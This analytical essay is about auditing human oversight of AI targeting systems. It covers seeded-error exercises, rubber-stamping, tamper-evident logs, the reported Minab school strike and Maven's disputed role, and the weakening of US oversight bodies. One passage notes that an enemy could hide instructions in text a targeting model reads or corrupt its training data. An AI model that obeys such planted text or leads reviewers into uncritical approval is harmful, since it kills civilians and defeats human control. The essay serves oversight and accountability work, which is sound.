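A low catch rate may reflect automation bias, rubber-stamping or both. Auditors can find out which by changing one thing at a time in an exercise.

Suppose analysts under normal conditions catch 20 per cent of seeded errors. If they catch 70 per cent when given ten minutes and the full file, their working conditions caused the problem, and the remedy is more time and better evidence. If the extra time and evidence make no difference but the catch rate rises sharply when auditors hide the software's label, the label is swaying their judgment. If none of the changes helps, the analysts may lack the skill, or the images may not show the difference between the two kinds of truck.

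Hiding the label also helps auditors measure reliance. When an analyst approves a truck that the software has labelled a launcher, the analyst may have followed the label or reached the same conclusion unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases in which the person already agreed with the AI, because they can't show whether the person relied on it. To identify these cases, auditors need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice.

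The simplest way to tell whether the software changed an analyst's judgment is to ask for that judgment before showing the software's label, as the aircraft-recognition survey did. The analyst records "fuel truck", "water tanker" or "unsure", sees the label, and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used such a procedure. Among cases where the analyst's first answer was right and the software was wrong, the share in which the analyst switched directly measures the harm done by the advice.

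Asking analysts to record their own answer before they see the software's may change the behavior auditors are trying to measure. TechDispatch says this practice, whose use in radiology it describes, can reduce automation bias, so analysts could look more careful in the exercise than they are on an ordinary shift. The software also chooses which pictures analysts see, and analysts who know it flagged a picture already have part of its advice. Auditors can reduce this second problem by mixing in pictures the software did not flag.

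Another method is to compare analysts who see the system's label with analysts who do not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses people who worked without AI as a control group for experiments that recorded no first answers. If 40 per cent of analysts without the label reject a nomination, and only 10 per cent of those with the label do, the label has removed three-quarters of the potential disagreement. Calculating this separately for right and wrong nominations shows whether the lost disagreement was justified.

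Auditors can also give completed cases to a second reviewer who sees only the evidence, not the first reviewer's decision. TechDispatch distinguishes this kind of independent assessment from the more common arrangement in which one person checks another's decision. In that arrangement, a captain who sees a colonel's approval on a file has a reason to agree with it.

When two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong or the evidence is ambiguous, and someone has to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. If each reviewer independently missed 40 per cent of errors, both would miss only 16 per cent. But if the file they both use lacks the one picture that shows a water tank, they will probably make the same mistake. Auditors should therefore also investigate some of the cases on which the reviewers agreed.

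### The clock, the screen and the staff

Decision times are easy to collect, but auditors should compare them across cases because an average doesn't show how people divide their time. If clear and ambiguous nominations both take 30 seconds, the staff are probably following a routine. Auditors should also check how times change with the length of the queue, because a unit that averages five minutes per nomination may spend only one minute on each when 200 are waiting. Long times alone are weak evidence of careful review, since an analyst may have left a file open over lunch.

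Auditors inspect the interface by trying to do the operator's job at the same screen, with the same permissions. They check how recent the original image is, how many steps it takes to open, and whether approving needs one click while rejecting needs a written explanation. TechDispatch warns that even the colours on a display can push people towards accepting a decision too quickly. The green light that Israeli staff reportedly used for buildings with low estimated occupancy would be worth checking for this effect.

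Showing people more information can make them worse at catching an AI's errors. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, an AI made one assessment from a car's photographs and another from its specifications. When the two agreed, showing both raised the share of correct advice people accepted from 71 to 80 per cent, but lowered the share of errors they caught from 38 to 25 per cent. When the two disagreed, showing this made no difference. The researchers kept the AI equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no reason to trust it. Both assessments came from the same underlying model, so one was not independent confirmation of the other.

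The result comes from used-car listings, only a few of which were wrong, but the same thing could easily happen on a targeting screen. An image label and a written summary may seem to confirm each other even though the summary relied on the label. Auditors should trace apparently separate pieces of evidence back to their sources and test whether analysts can tell when two pieces share a source.

They should also check what the screen leaves out. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If software sends only nominations with low confidence scores for a full review, even an excellent team will never examine a mistake with a high score.

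Auditors can use confidential interviews to learn what the figures leave unclear. They might ask analysts when they last approved a target despite having doubts, and what happened to the last person who rejected one that a commander wanted. Auditors should speak to people on every shift, without their superiors present, and keep names out of the report. In a small unit, a distinctive story may still identify whoever told it. People also forget, excuse themselves and settle scores, so auditors should check what they hear against decision times and past cases.

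### How civilian regulators check human review

European data-protection law gives people some protection against significant decisions made entirely by machines, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely approves the result. A Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which organisations can't escape the rules "by fabricating human involvement". Regulators have therefore had to work out how to recognise when human review is only a formality.

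Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said that regular monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

The ICO's *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI, advises organisations to set out how they sample decisions, how many they check and what error rate they will tolerate. They should also record why reviewers overrule the AI, keep caseloads manageable and be able to re-examine decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The guide also suggests "mystery shopping", a method similar to seeding errors, in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

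The ICO found rubber-stamping when it looked at hiring. The regulator dealt with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their software only supported decisions, because managers reviewed its scores and chose the candidates, but the evidence indicated that in practice the software was often making the decisions. In a case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully and rejects the red ones after a glance, despite being trained to review all the scores.

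That manager's average reading time could look respectable even if the manager carefully reviews one group of people and accepts the system's output for another with little scrutiny. Targeting staff might do the reverse, studying the doubtful nominations and quickly approving those with high scores, so auditors should break down their results by score and type of target.

The hiring case also shows why auditors can't rely on an organisation's description of its own process, even a sincere one.

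Civilian regulators can learn about errors from complaints, a source of evidence that military auditors mostly lack. An applicant whom a machine has wrongly rejected can complain, and TechDispatch recommends using such complaints to find patterns of error. People whom software has wrongly marked as targets don't know it, and a strike may kill them. After a strike, reports from survivors and aid workers can provide some of the missing evidence, but they can't reveal wrong approvals that never led to a strike.

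Civilian organisations also rely on reviewing samples after the fact. TechDispatch acknowledges that harm may already have happened by then, and suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For targets that will still be there next week, a military could have some of these extra reviews done before the strike.

### Frameworks for effective oversight

To measure oversight, auditors still need to define what good oversight is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. The paper describes three levels of ambition. The lowest is for people to take over when the AI fails. The next is for them to detect its errors, which in targeting is what the catch rate measures. The highest is for people and AI together to do better than either would alone.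 To test that, auditors would also need the false rejection rate and separate results for analysts and software each working alone.

The framework treats monitoring as signal detection, which helps auditors find where a review failed. In the case of the water tanker, they would first ask whether a clearer picture was available and whether the analyst noticed it, then whether the analyst understood what it showed and could act on it.

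Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two people with formal responsibility for oversight would each leave the work to the other. This suggests the template can reveal bad oversight arrangements on paper, but the trials didn't test whether using it reduces harm.

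*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further by matching each condition for effective review with an indicator to measure it. Most of these indicators would also apply to targeting.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors caught without the software's help |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Gaps in the evidence attached to decisions |
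| Independent judgment | Share of decisions recorded before the advice appeared; how often the two disagreed |
| Vigilance | Catch rate over time; rejection rate compared with the software's known error rate |
| Power to stop | Time taken to halt the system in exercises |

An analyst's record of approving every nomination is weak evidence of poor review unless the analyst has handled many of them. The article says that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't really reviewing. But if 1 per cent of nominations are wrong, an analyst who handles 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no errors. After 500 nominations, that chance is below 1 per cent, and approving all of them would be very suspicious.

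The article also argues that when people face too many decisions to review properly, it can be better to let a machine act within fixed limits and audit a sample afterwards. This makes sense for blocking a suspicious internet connection, which someone can restore, but not for a strike, which nobody can undo. By the article's criteria, irreversible actions need individual approval with enough time for an informed decision, so if an audit finds that reviewers can't give each nomination that time, the answer is fewer nominations or more reviewers.

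None of these frameworks has a proven pass mark. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people, and even the West Point study tested cadets. Auditors would have to build their own records of the performance of trained targeting staff. The first few audits would be more useful for comparing units and procedures than for declaring any of them safe.

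### When reviewers know that auditors are watching

People tend to work more carefully under observation. An analyst who knows that today's exercise contains seeded errors will look for them, and may spend four minutes on a nomination that would normally take 40 seconds. Auditors can detect this by comparing decision times in the exercise and on ordinary shifts. They can also run many short exercises without announcing which contain seeded errors.

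Because analysts try harder when observed, a bad result is more informative than a good one. Analysts who miss most of the errors under observation are unlikely to do better when tired on a night shift, while catching nearly all of them shows what analysts can do but not what they usually do. Exercises should also reproduce the pressure of real operations because, as Bode notes, people defer to machines more under stress. Even a realistic exercise can't reproduce an analyst's fear that a launcher they reject as a target will fire on their own side.

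Measurement can also worsen behaviour once careers depend on the results. If commanders learn that a 95 per cent approval rate looks suspicious, they may tell staff to reject one nomination in ten. Staff could meet that target by rejecting at random, which would leave the share of wrong approvals unchanged. A target for the catch rate alone would reward them for rejecting almost everything. Auditors would have to assess wrong approvals and wrong rejections together, on cases the unit has not seen before.

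## Records and the reconstruction of a strike

Exercises show how analysts perform on cases that auditors have prepared. To find out why a real strike went wrong, auditors need records made at the time, because people forget what happened and some have reason to hide it. The Vincennes investigators could check the crew's reports against the ship's data, without which they would have had to rely almost entirely on what the crew told them.

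### What the record has to contain

A targeting system's audit log needs at least seven kinds of entry. In the coast road example, these entries would let auditors trace how a water tanker was mistaken for a fuel truck and bombed.

| Entry in the log | What auditors could learn about the tanker |
|---|---|
| Each data source, with the date of collection and of the last check | Whether the picture was an hour old or a month old |
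| Version and settings of each model, including the threshold | Whether this version was known to confuse the two kinds of truck |
| The output as displayed | Whether the analyst saw a score of 62 per cent or only the words "fuel truck" |
| Warnings, and how people responded | Whether the software flagged poor visibility and someone dismissed the alert |
| Who opened the file, when and for how long | Whether anyone looked at the full picture |
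| Changes to the nomination | Whether someone removed a note of doubt |
| The decision, who made it and their reasons at the time | Why the officer approved the strike |

Because people correct databases, the log has to keep old versions of each entry. If a clerk corrects a tanker's entry after a strike and the old version is lost, an auditor who opens the file a month later can't see what the entry said at the time of the strike. The log also has to record separately when someone last edited an entry and when someone last checked that it was true. Otherwise, reformatting 10,000 old entries would make them all look recently checked.

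Keeping the exact model and its inputs lets auditors rerun a case with one thing changed. If the system stops recommending a target once they correct an outdated entry, that entry was necessary for the recommendation. This test works even when nobody can explain the model's inner workings. A language model's answers vary between runs, so auditors would need the original answer and many repeated runs.

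Küsters and Conradie argue that keeping such records makes enemy manipulation easier to detect. An enemy could hide instructions in text that a language model reads, corrupt the model's training data or feed false signals to sensors. A supervisor might then approve a target that the enemy had, in effect, chosen.

The log also needs protection from tampering by the people whose actions it records. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry changes its code and every code after it. Someone outside the unit has to hold a copy of the latest code, because the unit could otherwise alter an entry and recalculate the codes without being detected.

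Auditors need interviews as well as logs, because no log captures everything. If a colonel telephones an analyst and tells her to approve a target, the log will contain her approval but not the call.

### Human beyond the loop

Küsters and Conradie use the term "human beyond the loop" for AI systems that select targets and whose actions nobody can afterwards reconstruct or audit for compliance with the law of armed conflict. When a human is only "out of the loop", nobody authorises the attack when it happens, but investigators may still be able to trace its cause.

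The definition refers to autonomous target selection, but Küsters and Conradie's example is broader. They describe a language model that recommends targets through reasoning that nobody logs and later reviewers can't interpret, in an institution whose incentives prevent any review. Even if a supervisor in the loop approved every strike, people may be unable to establish a week later why the model recommended those targets.

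On this reading, the category depends on record-keeping as much as on technology. A targeting cell that worked on paper and burned its notes would have much the same problem, and a military could remove some AI systems from the category by logging what they do.

Nobody can fully explain an image model's labels, so it is hard to say how much explanation is enough. A workable standard would be that reviewers can establish what went into the system, what came out and what people did with the output.

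It also matters who can reconstruct a strike. Küsters and Conradie write of "authorized" reviewers, so a strike that a military can explain internally but refuses to explain publicly would fall outside their category. The strike on the school in Minab may be such a case.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) places the school less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

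The evidence that the attack was American is strong. Experts identified the missile in a video from the area as a Tomahawk, and one of them told CBS News that neither Iran nor Israel has any. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school in a US airstrike. President Trump blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. No US official has offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

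The death toll is less certain. The UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, or at least 182 in total, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Since 168 appears both as a count of children and as a count of everyone killed, someone has probably mislabelled it. Targeting records can't settle the toll, so investigators would have to match names against the school's register, hospital records and burial records.

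#### Old information and bypassed warnings

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. In March, CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited two sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings, who said US Central Command had created the target coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images support this account. The school was once inside the IRGC compound, but Livingstone reports Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

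Bloomberg later spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises the review's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. US databases had listed the compound as military for years, although a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

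Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common in targeting but is only a starting point. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

Some commanders may have known that the information was old. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN later reported that two of the sources said senior commanders had bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

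Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but that it didn't. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in other software or concerned the target list as a whole. A general notice that much of a database is old is easy to ignore and gives no particular reason to doubt one building. Ignoring an alert attached to the Minab entry would have been much harder to excuse. Auditors would need the exact wording of any alert, the names of those who received it and a record of what each of them did next.

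#### Whether AI chose the school

Sources conflict on whether AI selected the school, partly because they describe different steps. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They say the compound probably came from a target list that US staff had built over decades. They also say people would have reviewed it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images if something looked wrong. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison.

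Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. This is compatible with much of Albergotti's account, because people could have put the compound on the list years earlier and the software could have moved it from the list into that day's plan. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the internal review, but they were anonymous, and the review is still secret.

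EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show how carefully the person checked. The headline of Erfan's article overstates the case against AI, since the article lists overreliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff.

Küsters and Conradie made a stronger claim in April, writing that it was "increasingly certain" that Claude, within Maven, had identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack essay and a Guardian article whose headline contrasts blaming AI with a "far more worrying" truth. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents in Maven. The claim that Claude picked the school is unproven without its prompts and outputs.

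Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have found the school. That may be true of software instructed to make those checks. According to Bloomberg, staff assumed that Maven was checking for outdated intelligence, but it apparently was not. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that people missed. Erfan treats this function as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. Its addition suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

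#### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon appears able to explain much of this already. Associated Press (2026) cites a US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that a formal investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold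 Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, after the 3 November elections. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) therefore did not have the Pentagon's report when they examined, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict.

| Question | Current evidence | Records that could settle it |
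|---|---|---|
| Who fired the missiles? | Strong evidence that the US did; no official admission | Launch logs and the coordinates programmed into each missile |
| How many people died? | Disputed | Names, school register, hospital and burial records |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Reported by several outlets and supported by satellite images | Every version of the database entry, with the date of each check |
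| Did commanders bypass warnings? | Reported by anonymous sources | Text of each alert, recipients, times and responses |
| Did Maven recommend the site? | Reported by anonymous sources; others blame lists that people built | The target list before and after Maven processed it, and Maven's output as displayed |
| Did Claude identify the school? | Asserted without direct evidence | The model's version, prompts, source files and answers |
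| How carefully did people review the site? | Mostly unknown; civilian-harm specialists reportedly did not assess it | Viewing times, requests for new imagery, approvals and reasons |

Most of these records would be in different systems, and the lack of a link between two systems was reportedly part of what went wrong. Each target would need to keep the same identifying number from the first database entry to the damage assessment, so that auditors could connect the records and reconstruct the strike.

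### Counting harm from outside

Outsiders can still learn something without access to targeting logs. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis Airwars published in November 2026, uses those records to look for a change after Maven's image-recognition software arrived in the country. According to Katrina Manson's history, the software arrived in December 2017 at an airbase where US special forces were stationed.

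The design is a simple comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. The last row of this table follows from the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
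| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to somewhat more than 30 in 153, but this is weak evidence of a change because chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

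Other changes at about the same time could each have increased civilian deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

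It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Manson recounts that analysts in Somalia soon abandoned the first version. She writes that early models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

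Shabibi (2026) concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, in the version published by The Intercept, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but this comparison could hardly have shown a benefit. If Maven had prevented ten deaths, the looser rules could have hidden the improvement.

Airwars could do a much better study if it knew whether each strike used Maven, because it could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules. It would still have to allow for the possibility that staff used the software mainly on difficult targets. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified.

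Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, does not address the figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

The US military's own counts would be a poor substitute for outside ones. In 2019, US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of the command's strikes. By February 2020, the official total was two civilian deaths, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139 since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

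Counts by outside groups also change. The minimum figures in Shabibi's study add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' 2020 minimum for the whole period since 2007, presumably because Airwars later added or reassessed incidents. Such revisions are good practice, but they mean a comparison between two periods can depend partly on how thoroughly researchers have investigated each.

Repeating the study on current operations would be harder. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

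### Divided responsibility

Even when the facts of a strike are known, it may remain unclear who was to blame. During the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the men were on their way home. Shabibi reports that the military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

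The software was right that there was a vehicle, and someone then decided it was a threat. Auditors would want to know whether the screen showed only the label "vehicle" or one that suggested a threat, and what else the commander knew.

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) considers who should be accountable when many people share control over military AI. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that accountability gaps for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than the existing gap for soldiers' honest mistakes. Bo replies that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate, so accountability should cover the errors of the whole system of people, software and procedures. An auditor, unlike a criminal court, can report on that whole system.

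On the reported facts, several groups could have prevented the strike in Minab. The people who maintained the main database could have received the analyst's note from 2019. Palantir could have built a check for old intelligence into Maven, and Central Command staff could have done that check themselves instead of expecting the software to do it. Commanders could have acted on the warnings. The Pentagon's leaders could have kept Central Command's civilian-harm team, which Erfan says they cut from ten people to one. Any of these steps might have been enough, so each group can truthfully say that another could have stopped the strike, and blame can't be divided neatly into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

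A log records what people did, but it may not show what their jobs required. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". To test that statement, auditors would need Palantir's contract and the orders and job descriptions of the staff who used Maven. They might find that nobody was assigned to check the age of the intelligence.

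Even a clear record of who approved a target may identify the wrong person as responsible. Küsters and Conradie describe a "tracing condition" for meaningful human control, under which someone must understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for its use. Suppose an officer approved the Minab target because a superior had wrongly told them that Maven checked for outdated intelligence. The log would contain the officer's name, but the superior's mistake would better explain why the target was approved.

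What each person knew also affects criminal liability. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. A commander who dismissed a specific warning that the building might be a school would be more likely to be liable than one who saw only an old military label. Records could also clear an analyst who raised a doubt and was overruled, so junior staff have a reason to want thorough logs even if their superiors do not.

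## What makes an auditor independent, and which existing bodies qualify

Thorough logs are of little use if only the people whose decisions they record can read them. The Pentagon probably has most of the records that could explain the strike in Minab, but it decides who sees them. An outside auditor would have to be free of that control, which can take several forms.

### The parts of independence

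In the coast road example, a commander who wanted to weaken an audit would have at least six ways to do it.

| Question about the auditor | How a commander could exploit a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses it? | Replace an auditor who found too many wrong approvals |
| Who pays for it? | Cut its staff until it can examine only one unit a year |
| What can it see without permission? | Release the approved nominations but not the rejected ones |
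| Who chooses its cases? | Offer a quiet week with the most experienced analysts |
| Can it publish? | Classify the finding about water tankers |
| Must anyone respond? | File the report and change nothing |

*Congress Perhaps?*, a 2018 paper by the Washington research institute CNAS on oversight of US drone strikes, reduces meaningful oversight to having enough information about an activity and some means of changing it. The other questions matter because they determine whether an auditor can keep its access and influence after embarrassing someone powerful.

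If auditors could order a unit to change its software's threshold, they would share responsibility for the results and would later have to audit their own decision. A common compromise is to let the audited body reject recommendations but require it to reply in writing by a deadline, with reasons for any rejection.

An independent body can still lack the skills to audit military AI. It needs machine-learning engineers to rerun models, and human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, to design good exercises with seeded errors. It also needs people who have worked a targeting shift, and almost all of them gained that experience in the armed forces. Serving officers who expect to return to their units have a reason to audit leniently. Hiring retired officers, and keeping them away from audits of their old units, would reduce this problem.

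### Legal advisers and senior reviewers

Seven kinds of US body already do some of this work. They differ a lot in who controls them.

| Body | Main job | Who can dismiss its head | Who mostly chooses its cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders' legal advisers | Advise whether an attack is lawful | Pentagon leaders and the president | Commanders |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Approves autonomous weapons | The reviewers are Pentagon leaders | Programmes seeking approval |
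| Operational test office | Judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions | The president | The office |
| Civilian-harm offices | Help forces prevent civilian harm and learn from it | Pentagon leaders | Pentagon leaders |
| Inspector general | Investigates the department | The president | The inspector general |
| Government Accountability Office | Audits the government for Congress | Congress | Congress |
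| Congressional committees | Write laws and control the budget | Their own chamber | Committee chairs |

Military lawyers are closest to the decision and can examine a target before the strike, when an objection can still save lives. US law forbids anyone in the Defence Department to interfere with their independent legal advice to commanders, but it does little to protect their jobs. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers as part of a wider reduction in measures to prevent civilian casualties. Lawyers in a targeting cell also work from the same file as everyone else. If the file lists a water tanker as a fuel truck, their advice will rest on that error even if their legal reasoning is sound.

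The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. These officials include under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can stop a weapon, which no auditor could do, but they work for the department that wants it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

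The directive's scope is a bigger problem for targeting software than its reviewers' loyalties. The senior review covers autonomous weapons, so Maven can recommend thousands of targets to people without going through that review. According to Just Security, a provision in the House's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI that materially influences decisions about using force.

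### The operational test office

Congress created the operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The president appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress and has a legal right to any departmental records the job requires. In operational tests, ordinary military users operate equipment under realistic conditions. Such tests could reveal problems both in targeting software and in how people use it, but the office does not examine real strikes.

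In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its staff. He estimated this would save $300 million a year and wrote that these functions did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office lost most of its staff at least partly because it planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project.

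The order cut the testing office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that this had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

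The widely quoted fall from 126 posts to 30 is slightly out of date. A table in GAO's report lists posts by area, and these add up to 30 in June 2025 but 45 in January 2026. The table probably leaves some posts out, since it accounts for only 89 before the cuts. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

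The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. That leaves nearly four programmes for each of the 45 posts, up from about two. Staff told GAO that programmes had left the list for reasons including cancellations and mergers, so staff shortages do not explain the whole reduction.

The cuts also disrupted the office's access to its test data, which a nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed. When Hegseth's order stopped the support contract, staff had trouble getting the data for about two months, although they still had a legal right to it. They also lost some of their secure rooms for working on classified programmes. Auditors of targeting software would be just as vulnerable if a contractor held the logs or if they had no secure place to read them.

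The office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Warren and her co-author, Representative Donald Norcross, are Democrats and critics of the cuts, but Terrill (2026) also reports the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The letter quotes a law requiring the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, but the quoted words do not explicitly require the Pentagon to keep that version online. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to have these reports, which the department made public for about 40 years.

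### The civilian-harm offices

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023 to help US forces prevent civilian deaths and learn from those they caused. Its specialists had some of the skills an audit would need, since they studied why forces misidentify people. Federal law requires the defence secretary to operate the center, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the one in Minab. The center has also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

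These cuts were much deeper than those in the rest of the department. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) puts the Pentagon's overall loss of civilian employees in 2025 at about 10 per cent. The center's staff, some of whom were troops or contractors, shrank by 78 per cent, and the test office lost 76 per cent of its authorised posts before some were restored.

Commanders had advised against the cuts. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) describes a poll from early 2025 in which Hegseth gave senior commanders three options: cut 65 per cent of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end it. Nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command wanted to keep its whole team of 16 and warned in a memo that cuts would make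 US operations less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

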